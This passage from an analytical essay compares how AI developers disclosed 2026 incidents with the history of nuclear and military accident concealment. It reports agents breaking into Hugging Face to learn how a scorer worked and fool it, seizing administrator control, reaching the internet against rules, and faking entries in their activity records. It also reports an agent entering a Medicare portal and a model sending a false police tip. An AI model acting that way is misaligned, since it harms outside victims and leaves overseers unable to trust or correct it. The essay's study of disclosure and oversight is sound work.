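| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face); July 21 (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | About September 24 (Australian government) |
| Google's Gemini tests | May | | | September |
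| Anthropic's false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |
| Anthropic's visa applications | | | | October 9 |

Three of the cases have all four dates. The next table shows them as days since the start of each breach, with August 12 as the date OpenAI detected the Medicare breach and OpenAI's own announcement as the end of the Hugging Face case.

| Case | Days to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication | Total |
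|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 55 | 29 | 14 | 98 |
| False police tip | 72 | 9 | 2 | 83 |

The Gemini breaches took about four months to become public. Without a detection date, we cannot tell whether Google was slow to notice them or slow to disclose them.

### Late detection and late disclosure

In all three complete cases, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to notify the victim once it knew. Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and told Philadelphia's police nine days later. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

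A company can only conceal incidents it has noticed, and how many it notices depends partly on how closely it chooses to look. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it used this mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff and less on research runs like the one that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cybersecurity tests reward models for persistence in getting around obstacles, and that developers run these tests many thousands of times. Monitoring all of those runs costs money and can interrupt research. Competition could therefore make a company slow to notice incidents even if nobody decides to hide them.

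The eight days in the Hugging Face case also make OpenAI look better than it should, because its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared software service, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27 an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It took the service offline and made some repairs. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

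Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. The public first heard about the board on August 5, when OpenAI described it at a security conference, according to Fortune (2026), about ten weeks after the internal team had seen it. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the episode resembles the Soviet response to the 1983 control rod tests more than the false explanation of the Leningrad accident, because people in the organisation had the information but those who could have acted on it did not see how serious it was.

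OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Australia is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew that its agent had been inside a government system and the agency that ran the system did not. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relies mainly on press reports, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. But on August 26, during the delay, OpenAI was able to publish a long technical report on a separate incident, the Hugging Face attack, while the Australian government still did not know about the access to its system.

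The same blog cites a Guardian report on a September meeting between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, though it is unclear whether Altman knew of it. Of the delays in these cases, the silence between August 12 and September 10 comes closest to concealment, though OpenAI ended it without being asked and has since apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

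Habit may explain part of the delay. Software companies routinely investigate a vulnerability when they find one, then quietly tell the people who can fix it. OpenAI did this in July, when it told the maker of the shared software service about a flaw the day after discovering that agents had taken control. It did much the same with Medicare, emailing Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" at an address for tips from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. This routine suits a researcher who has found a weakness in somebody's website, but it is a poor way for a company to report that its own agent has already gained access.

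From September 10 the Australian government shared responsibility for the delay in telling the public. Services Australia needed a few days to confirm the flaw, and publishing it before then could have helped attackers. That reason for waiting became weaker once the agency took the portal offline on September 15. By September 18 officials were worried that OpenAI might disclose the breach too soon. The agency's head of information security wrote that day that he would ask the company to make nothing public "without mutual agreement". A briefing for the responsible minister, also that day, described the breach as "low impact" and flagged it as sensitive because of media interest in AI incidents.

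### What the investigations left out

OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack identifies the models involved, traces their actions, often to the minute, describes the missed warnings and sets out changes to the company's security and monitoring. But OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons and postponed a review of how its staff respond when a model misbehaves in training or testing. The report therefore states that responders saw no need to stop the test on June 27, but does not explain how they reached that judgement.

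OpenAI also invited METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research to examine the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report.

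The investigators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, which Redwood Research lists in its version of the report. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the main events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

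OpenAI set the study period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data the investigators saw dated from July 7 or later. They therefore did not examine the events of May or the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. As a result, neither investigation explains why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. OpenAI postponed that question in its own report, and its agreement with METR and Redwood kept them from pursuing it.

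OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of agents' activity, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their findings. They could not run the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of them. Agents based on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries, though all the ones they found were small experiments.

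Even with these limits, METR and Redwood added to OpenAI's account. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers that would help them pass the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI still wrote in its own August report that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. The two explanations overlap, but trying to deceive the people running a test is more worrying than looking up the answers.

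METR acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this concern had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. The admission matters because METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI's invitation and had no regulator behind them, unlike the Soviet inquiry that corrected the record on Chernobyl.

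Before it published its report, METR had described a much fuller investigation. According to The Decoder, METR thought investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. When Anthropic invited METR to study incidents at Anthropic, it offered better terms than OpenAI's. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

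### Why the companies published anyway

Despite these gaps, OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal that embarrassed them, often when no law required it. The public knows about the warnings OpenAI missed because OpenAI described them, which a company concerned only with lawsuits would not have done.

Both companies also revised initial accounts that had favoured their models. In July OpenAI said that its agents had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". By late August it was describing the agents' actions, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

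Anthropic went further, disclosing on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It attributed this to a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, which led to Claude being told it had no internet access when it did. In September Anthropic reported that Claude's behaviour had also been at fault, because it had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. The first account had understated the cause, probably because Anthropic did not yet know all of it, and Anthropic itself corrected the account within about two months. By comparison, the IAEA's advisers took six years to correct the account of Chernobyl that Soviet scientists had given them.

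Anthropic has even revised a published safety judgement. In February it rated the risk from its models as very low, but it later raised that rating to low after finding that it had left some safeguards switched off on platforms where contractors talk to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's admission that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

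One explanation for this openness is that the victims could have spoken first. That fits the Hugging Face attack well. Hugging Face had already published its own account, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server among the evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed anonymous for long. But Services Australia did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI emailed it, and Philadelphia's police did not know about the false murder tip until Anthropic told them, so fear of exposure by the victim cannot explain why the companies contacted them. It may explain why Anthropic published two days later, since the police were likely to disclose the tip once they knew about it.

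Pressure from journalists explains Google's confirmation better than it explains anything Anthropic did. Nothing suggests that a reporter was about to reveal the Philadelphia tip. Press coverage of the earlier incidents may still have persuaded Anthropic that the tip would look much worse if it came out later.

Staff who know about an incident might also force a company to disclose it, but there is little evidence for this. An internal team at OpenAI saw the message board in late May, and the public heard nothing about it until August. Employees may not have recognised that outsiders needed to know what they had seen. They had more reason to think so after July, when OpenAI brought in teams from across the company and METR's investigators interviewed nine of its researchers.

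The hope of shaping regulation fits more of the cases. A company that wants lawmakers to take its advice on reporting rules has to show that it reports its own incidents. Kwon told the Sydney inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and the company has offered to help Australia work out how developers and governments should disclose them. Anderson reported that Anthropic briefed the White House on its cases involving American government agencies.

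By mid-September OpenAI had also promised to publish incidents within six business days once they are ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to an email quoted by Information Age. If the longer limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to publish by August 28.

The false police tip is the best evidence that a company will sometimes disclose more than it has to. Anthropic could have argued that the model had broken no explicit rule. According to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything with destructive consequences, but did not specifically forbid filling in forms. Anthropic published the case anyway, and wrote that it did not want to play down the findings, because more capable models could do much greater harm in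 the same way.

But disclosure also did Anthropic little harm. The tip had gone to a spam folder, and publishing it made the company look candid, though it drew some mockery and an angry police statement. The Hugging Face attack was far more serious, but the victim had already made it public. Only the Medicare breach was both serious and unknown to its victim, and its developer took the longest to give notice after detection. One case cannot establish a pattern, and OpenAI did have billions of other runs to review. Still, the three cases are what one would expect if companies most readily disclosed incidents that would do them little harm or would come out anyway.

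The cases are also a biased sample because they all eventually became public. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025. If that review turns up another serious breach that no victim has noticed, how long OpenAI takes to give notice will be better evidence of its motives than anything it did in July.

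## The view that secrecy matters more than ownership

According to the third view, secrecy matters more than ownership, because a programme's chance of hiding an accident depends on whether somebody independent can examine its work. On this view, a programme that judges its own safety behind classification will conceal accidents even in a democracy, and even if a private contractor runs it. Much of the evidence about OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach comes from emails and text messages that reached the Australian parliament. If the agent had belonged to a classified programme, perhaps nobody outside the programme could have demanded those messages.

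Secrecy and self-supervision usually go together, but either can exist without the other. Security-cleared inspectors from a separate body can oversee a weapons plant that is closed to the public, while a company with no state secrets may have no inspector. If honesty depends on independent oversight, the weapons plant should be more honest than the company.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

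Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo guessed that laboratories typically tell the public about an important new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their findings and decide which warnings to take seriously. This group would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might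 leak.

He argues that government involvement would not help much. Project leaders would have good reason to tell the president early, because a president who had agreed to the secrecy would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. The argument therefore applies as much to a private company with secret government backing as to a state laboratory.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended, run by people who believe the goals match. He points out that SpaceX understands its rockets well, yet its test flights still explode, and the engineers then correct their mistakes and try again. Developers understand AGI far less well, and some faults might lead the system to hide them. One such fault could be catastrophic in a system already trusted with wide access.

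He once believed that openness would intensify the race between developers. By 2025 he thought that rivals were already going about as fast as they could and that China would learn of an American breakthrough by spying. He cites as a precedent the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, whose leaders kept it from Congress but failed to keep it from Stalin.

The main argument for secrecy is that it protects models from theft and misuse. A thief could use a stolen model to attack computer networks. Kokotajlo doesn't dismiss this risk. When Luisa Rodriguez asked him in an interview how plausible it was that China would steal a leading American model, he answered "quite plausible". His argument about rivals also has a gap. American companies presumably spy on each other less well than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so an announcement might still help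 an American competitor even if the Chinese government already knew what it contained.

Kokotajlo's answer is for developers to keep their internal models secret but publish what the models can do, along with a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the system is not endangering anyone. Developers would let employees criticise that case in public without asking permission, and would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He accepts that this would let some bad actors learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident in the details.

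The risk of theft is a serious objection to giving thousands of outsiders access, since attackers could use any of their accounts to get in, but it is a weak reason not to disclose accidents once someone has fixed the flaws that caused them.

The risk of theft also doesn't rule out reporting to a regulator that keeps secrets. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an event that undermines their case that a model poses no threat to national security. The agency could then examine the model and order changes at every relevant company. But the proposal covers only models that developers have released to the public, so it would miss the secret project that worries Kokotajlo. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal models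 too.

Kokotajlo's essay is a forecast supported by an analogy. Nuclear weapons programmes allow a better test, because governments have since opened some of their accident records.

### The Windscale fire

Two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, both ran the reactors and supervised their safety. Each reactor had a graphite core cooled by air from fans. Neutrons gradually knocked carbon atoms in the graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms stored energy that could escape as a sudden burst of heat. Operators therefore heated the core from time to time to release the energy in a controlled way.

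During one of these releases, on October 8, 1957, the operators thought the core was cooling too soon and heated it a second time. Fuel overheated and began to burn. The operators discovered the fire on October 10 and put it out with water the next day. By then radioactive iodine had drifted over farmland, and officials banned the sale of milk from an area that eventually covered about 200 square miles.

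The milk ban meant that the government could not hide the fire, and it gave children protection that the Soviet authorities failed to provide after Chernobyl. But the government withheld most of the explanation for the fire.

Sir William Penney, the physicist who had led the development of Britain's bomb, chaired the inquiry and delivered his report on October 26. His board concluded that the second heating had caused the accident because the operators applied it too soon and too rapidly. It also found that the reactor's temperature instruments were inadequate for the procedure, that the staff had no detailed manual for it, and that the Authority had divided responsibility for the reactors badly.

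Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, had just returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had promised to ask Congress to relax a 1946 law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons secrets, even with Britain. Macmillan feared that Penney's report would give opponents in Congress a reason to refuse. On November 8 he published a shorter account, which admitted that the instruments were inadequate but put much of the blame on errors of judgement by the staff. Congress changed the law the following summer. The British government released the full report in January 1988, after the usual thirty years.

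The government that played down the fire was elected, and it faced a free press and an opposition in parliament. The press and the opposition could force Macmillan to give an account of the fire, but they could not check it against a document they had not seen.

Windscale fits the claim about secrecy better than the claim about independence. Penney was a member of the Authority he was investigating, but his report was frank about its failings. Insiders assessed the accident fairly well, and a politician then kept their assessment from the public for diplomatic reasons. Britain created a nuclear inspectorate after the fire, under a 1959 law, but the law exempted the Authority's own sites.

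The Windscale fire can't show whether ownership or secrecy matters more, because the site was both state-owned and secret. The United States, by contrast, had reactors under several arrangements at once.

### Savannah River and Three Mile Island

The American government owned the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina, where reactors made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. Du Pont, a private chemical company, ran the reactors under contract, and no outside body licensed them. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Energy Department, needed the material for weapons and also supervised the reactors' safety.

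On September 30, 1988, members of Congress released a memorandum in which a Du Pont scientist listed 30 of the most significant reactor incidents at the plant since 1957. In 1960, operators trying to restart a reactor let its power rise dangerously fast. In 1970, a rod melted and contaminated part of a reactor building, and hundreds of workers took about three months to clean it up.

Du Pont said it had told the government's local office about the incidents, but Energy Department officials in Washington said the news had never reached them. The officials blamed a habit, dating back to the Manhattan Project, of treating any disclosure of an accident at a weapons site as a danger to national security. If both accounts are true, secrecy kept the incidents from the officials responsible for the plant as well as from the public.

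A private utility, Metropolitan Edison, ran Three Mile Island, a commercial nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over supervising civilian reactors in 1975. Early on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Local radio reported an emergency within hours. The company's first statements were too reassuring, and that afternoon the state's lieutenant governor told reporters that the situation was worse than the company had led him to believe.

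President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, which heard witnesses in public and reported seven months after the accident. It criticised the company, the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC. It also described a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a similar valve had stuck open and the operators had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged his colleagues to send out new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island in time.

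So a licensed commercial industry had failed to pass on a lesson, much as the Soviet nuclear industry would a few years later. The two cases differ in how soon outsiders learned of the failure.

The accident also gave companies a reason to watch one another. The economist Catherine Hausman (2013) explains in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* that reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they realised that an accident at one plant could lead to all of them being closed. The institute inspects reactors and spreads good practice. It keeps its assessments of individual plants confidential, so even this reform did not depend on publishing everything.

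Before the accident, Metropolitan Edison's staff had falsified tests that measured how much water was leaking from the reactor's cooling system. A former control-room operator exposed the practice, and in 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and did not contest six others. Having a separate regulator had not prevented the falsification, but prosecutors could bring criminal charges because the company's licence required it to run the tests and keep truthful records.

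Comparing Savannah River with Three Mile Island doesn't separate the effects of ownership and oversight, since one plant belonged to the government and the other to a company. Browns Ferry, in Alabama, helps to separate them because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, ran it under an NRC licence. On March 22, 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables, and the fire burned for hours and disabled safety equipment. The NRC published a detailed review within a year and later rewrote its fire rules.

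| Plant | Owner | Who supervised safety | When the accident became public | When the public got a full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale (1957) | British state | The public body that ran it | Within days | 1988 |
| Savannah River (incidents from 1957 to 1985) | US government | The agency that owned it | 1988 | 1988 or later |
| Browns Ferry (1975) | US government | The NRC | Within days | Within a year |
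| Three Mile Island (1979) | Private utility | The NRC | Within hours | After seven months |

Browns Ferry and Savannah River had the same ultimate owner, yet the public learned of the Browns Ferry fire within days and of some Savannah River reactor incidents only after three decades. This is good evidence that oversight can matter more than ownership, but it is not conclusive. Browns Ferry made electricity and had no military secrets to protect, and the Savannah River incidents were harder for outsiders to notice, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the NRC.

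In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside inspector for the secret nuclear weapons programme. Its staff can enter weapons sites and read classified documents. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but it publishes its recommendations unless they contain classified material, and the energy secretary has to answer them. A government can therefore keep the design of a bomb secret and still let outsiders judge whether the factory that makes it is safe.

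### Public and private owners under the same laws

A few famous accidents can mislead, particularly when people remember them because they were unusual. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, instead compared thousands of ordinary American facilities under two environmental laws that apply to both public bodies and companies. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's page *Clean Air Act (CAA) and Federal Facilities*, even federal facilities must meet the same air pollution requirements as private ones, with a few exceptions.

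The researchers studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. Public bodies owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the utilities. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of ownership by controlling for each facility's size, type, past violations and penalties, the population around it, and differences between states and years.

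| What Konisky and Teodoro measured | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Being out of compliance with air pollution rules | About 9 per cent more likely |
| Being a high-priority violator of those rules | About 20 per cent more likely |
| Violations of health standards for drinking water | About 14 per cent more |
| Violations of rules on testing and reporting drinking water | About 29 per cent more |
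| Receiving a fine after breaking air pollution rules | About 20 per cent less likely |

Public facilities that broke the rules also seemed a little less likely to face other kinds of punishment, but chance could explain those differences. When the researchers included every large source of air pollution instead of only power plants and hospitals, the gap in compliance with air rules was no longer statistically significant. They thought this was because the facilities varied so much.

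The rules on testing and reporting are the most relevant to concealment. A utility breaks them when it collects too few samples, analyses them badly, reports a violation late or fails to tell its customers about the quality of their water. Public utilities broke these rules more often, but the figures do not show why. A violation is not necessarily concealment, since a town may skip a test because it can't afford a technician.

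Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern through politics. A company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility may have to persuade elected officials to raise prices. Fining a town punishes the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator cannot realistically close the town's water supply. A public body may also have allies who can change the law. They recall that the TVA, which also owned Browns Ferry, lost a series of legal battles over the Tellico Dam in Tennessee and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

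These results count against the view that ownership hardly matters. Water utilities are not secret and they answer to a separate regulator, but public ones still did worse. Yet the proposed cause is that regulators have less power over public bodies, which suggests that an outside regulator needs leverage as well as formal independence. Only 15 of the public power plants and 73 of the public utilities were federal, so the study offers little direct evidence about a national weapons programme. Regulators could well have even less leverage there, since, as the researchers put it, the EPA could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

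Another study seems at first to support private ownership. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examined safety after American utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. Hausman compared changes in safety at those reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that stayed with utilities, which removes the effect of industry-wide trends.

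In the 2013 version of the study, the transfers were associated with 17 per cent fewer unplanned shutdowns and other sudden changes in power, 46 per cent fewer fires and 35 per cent fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC. Workers' average exposure to radiation fell by 18 per cent. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but they gave no sign that competition had made the plants less safe.

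The sellers, however, were mostly utilities that already belonged to private investors. State regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, whereas the new owners lost money whenever a reactor was out of action. Hausman therefore compared two kinds of private business, and her results do not show that private plants are safer than public ones. In a summary for a general audience, Hausman (2014) warned that the improvement probably depended on a strong regulator that could shut down unsafe plants. Without one, an owner might keep an unsafe reactor running to avoid losing income.

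The size of the improvement is also disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms.

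Neither Hausman nor Konisky and Teodoro measured concealment directly. Konisky and Teodoro counted violations and penalties in government records, so an accident that nobody recorded could not affect their results. Hausman deliberately chose events that are hard to hide, such as sudden changes in power, which show up in metered electricity supply. She also gathered cases in which the NRC penalised operators for withholding information or for punishing staff who raised concerns, but these include only the offenders the NRC caught.

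Evidence from two other studies of American reactors favours outside scrutiny, but the measured benefits can be small. Plants with longer licensing reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, according to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), though other differences between careful and careless builders might explain this. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC tended to send its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points.

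### Accidents in military AI

The armed forces of democracies now run AI programmes in the conditions that proponents of the secrecy view consider most dangerous. In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats off California. Reuters reported that one boat stalled, and that while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, in another test, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

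A person with direct knowledge of the two accidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomous software from another supplier. The Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests suspended a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris defended the safety of its product.

The public learned all this from journalists. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and spoke to a dozen people familiar with the programme. The trade publication Defense Scoop first reported the capsizing. The Navy declined to comment on either accident, as did Saronic and BlackSea, the private companies that built the boats. Three months before the collision, the Navy office that buys the boats had posted on LinkedIn to celebrate a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's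 vessels.

The companies' silence fits the secrecy view, since private contractors behaved just as the Navy did. But it may have had simpler causes. Companies that depend on one customer rarely embarrass it, and the Navy may not have finished its investigation. The leaks also show that a military programme in a country with a free press is less secret than its rules suggest.

American officers sometimes describe failed tests themselves. In 2021 an Air Force general told a conference about an experimental target-recognition program that seemed to be right about 90 per cent of the time. When it had to work from an unfamiliar angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported the same confidence. The story was a useful warning to other officers, and he could tell it without naming a weapon in service or anyone who had come to harm.

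Accidents that kill allies are harder to keep secret. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British defence ministry published its findings the next year. They included faults in how the Patriot's software classified targets and in the jet's own equipment. In 2005 a panel of advisers to the Pentagon released a short summary of its review of the Patriot's performance, but not the full report.

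The armed forces also have procedures for publishing reports on accidents that involve secrets. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force usually runs two investigations. In one, investigators promise witnesses confidentiality, and the findings stay within the military. The other produces a public report, and the Air Force has published many of these on crashes of its Reaper drones. This procedure applies only when someone dies or is seriously injured, or when expensive equipment is lost. It would not apply if a program recommended the wrong target and an analyst overruled it.

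As far as outsiders can tell, the Pentagon has no comparable public register of AI accidents. There is no official public count of how often its AI systems have failed in tests or in use, and outsiders can't work out a rate from occasional press reports. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a public database, covers the drone boat accidents. But the database draws on news coverage, and software wrote the entry's summary, so it adds no independent evidence. The government may keep fuller records that outsiders can't check.

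The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the job of judging weapons independently of the people who buy them. Congress created the office in 1983 after complaints that the armed services were passing their own weapons too easily. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, and publishes an annual report on how major weapons performed under realistic conditions. Since the report for 2021, some findings have appeared only in a restricted edition for officials and Congress.

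In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant and that the cuts would help get weapons to troops faster. The office had recently issued guidance on testing AI and autonomous weapons, which are hard to assess because their behaviour can change with new data or in an unfamiliar setting. With fewer people it will presumably examine fewer systems or examine them less closely, so a drop in the number of faults it finds would not show that the weapons have improved.

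European law leaves a similar gap. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, not its owner, so it covers private contractors as fully as defence ministries. A company may therefore have to report serious incidents involving its civilian systems under the Act, but not those involving its purely military ones. If a police force later adopts a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

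## Does national prestige cause concealment?

Secrecy makes an accident easier to hide, but someone also needs a motive to hide it. In government programmes, people tend to assume that the motive is national prestige. They often fail to distinguish prestige from officials' concern for their careers and fear of punishment, which can lead to different behaviour.

Officials protecting national prestige can tell their superiors everything, because their superiors also want the country to look capable. They keep the news from foreigners and the public. Officials protecting their careers have most to fear from their superiors, so they hide the accident from them first, as Chinese local officials did with HIV infections in the 1990s. Fear of punishment, which affects companies as much as ministries, makes people careful about what reaches a court or a regulator. Governments also conceal accidents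 for other reasons. Harold Macmillan held back most of the Windscale report because he wanted Congress to share nuclear secrets with Britain.

### When concealment pays

All three motives give people more to lose by being honest, so one simple rule can represent them. The rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let D be the cost of disclosing an accident, K the extra penalty if someone conceals it and is found out, and p the chance of discovery. A person who discloses pays D for certain. A person who conceals pays nothing if the secret holds and D + K if it does not, which comes to p(D + K) on average. Concealment therefore pays when

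p(D + K) < D, or p < D/(D + K).

Suppose that a concealed accident has a 0.6 chance of being discovered (p), that disclosing it brings a loss of 10 (D), and that being caught concealing it adds a further loss of 10 (K). The expected loss from concealment is 0.6 × 20 = 12, so disclosure brings the smaller loss. Now suppose the same accident happens in a programme that the country's leaders have celebrated as a national triumph, which raises D to 20. Disclosure then brings a loss of 20, while the expected loss from concealment is 0.6 × 30 = 18, so concealment brings the smaller loss.

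Each row of the table after the second starts from the prestige case and changes one thing.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programme (D = 10, K = 10, p = 0.6) | 10 | 12 | Disclosure |
| Prestige raises D to 20 | 20 | 18 | Concealment |
| A safe harbour spares those who come forward 5 | 15 | 18 | Disclosure |
| The penalty for concealment, K, rises to 15 | 20 | 21 | Disclosure |
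| Better detection raises p to 0.7 | 20 | 21 | Disclosure |
| Harsher punishment for the accident itself raises D to 25 | 25 | 21 | Concealment |
| Prestige raises K to 20 as well | 20 | 24 | Disclosure |

A safe harbour is a promise of lighter treatment for people who report, such as the limited immunity that American pilots get for reporting their errors. It encourages reporting because someone who is caught hiding an accident still faces the full penalty. Punishing the accident itself more heavily discourages reporting, because it also increases the penalty for people who admit to it.

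The last row shows that prestige does not necessarily favour concealment, because a government that cares about its standing may also dread being caught in a lie. If prestige doubles both D and K, concealment is still the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. Prestige favours concealment only when leaders fear the accident more than being caught hiding it, or when they think exposure is unlikely. Leaders who expect the truth to come out after they have left office may treat K as close to zero.

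The rule doesn't account for people who disclose because they think it right, whatever the consequences for them, or for people who never notice that there is anything to disclose. Members of an organisation also face different consequences, so a disclosure that would ruin a manager may barely affect the engineer who knows what happened.

Some evidence suggests that people in organisations seldom calculate like this. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) reviewed research on managers as "amoral calculators" who break rules when the gains exceed the likely penalty. Some famous cases fit, such as the American electrical manufacturers whose executives fixed prices knowing it was illegal. But she also cites a study of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only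 two. The cost-benefit rule is better at predicting the direction in which a new law will shift behaviour than at describing how people decide.

### China's death ceilings

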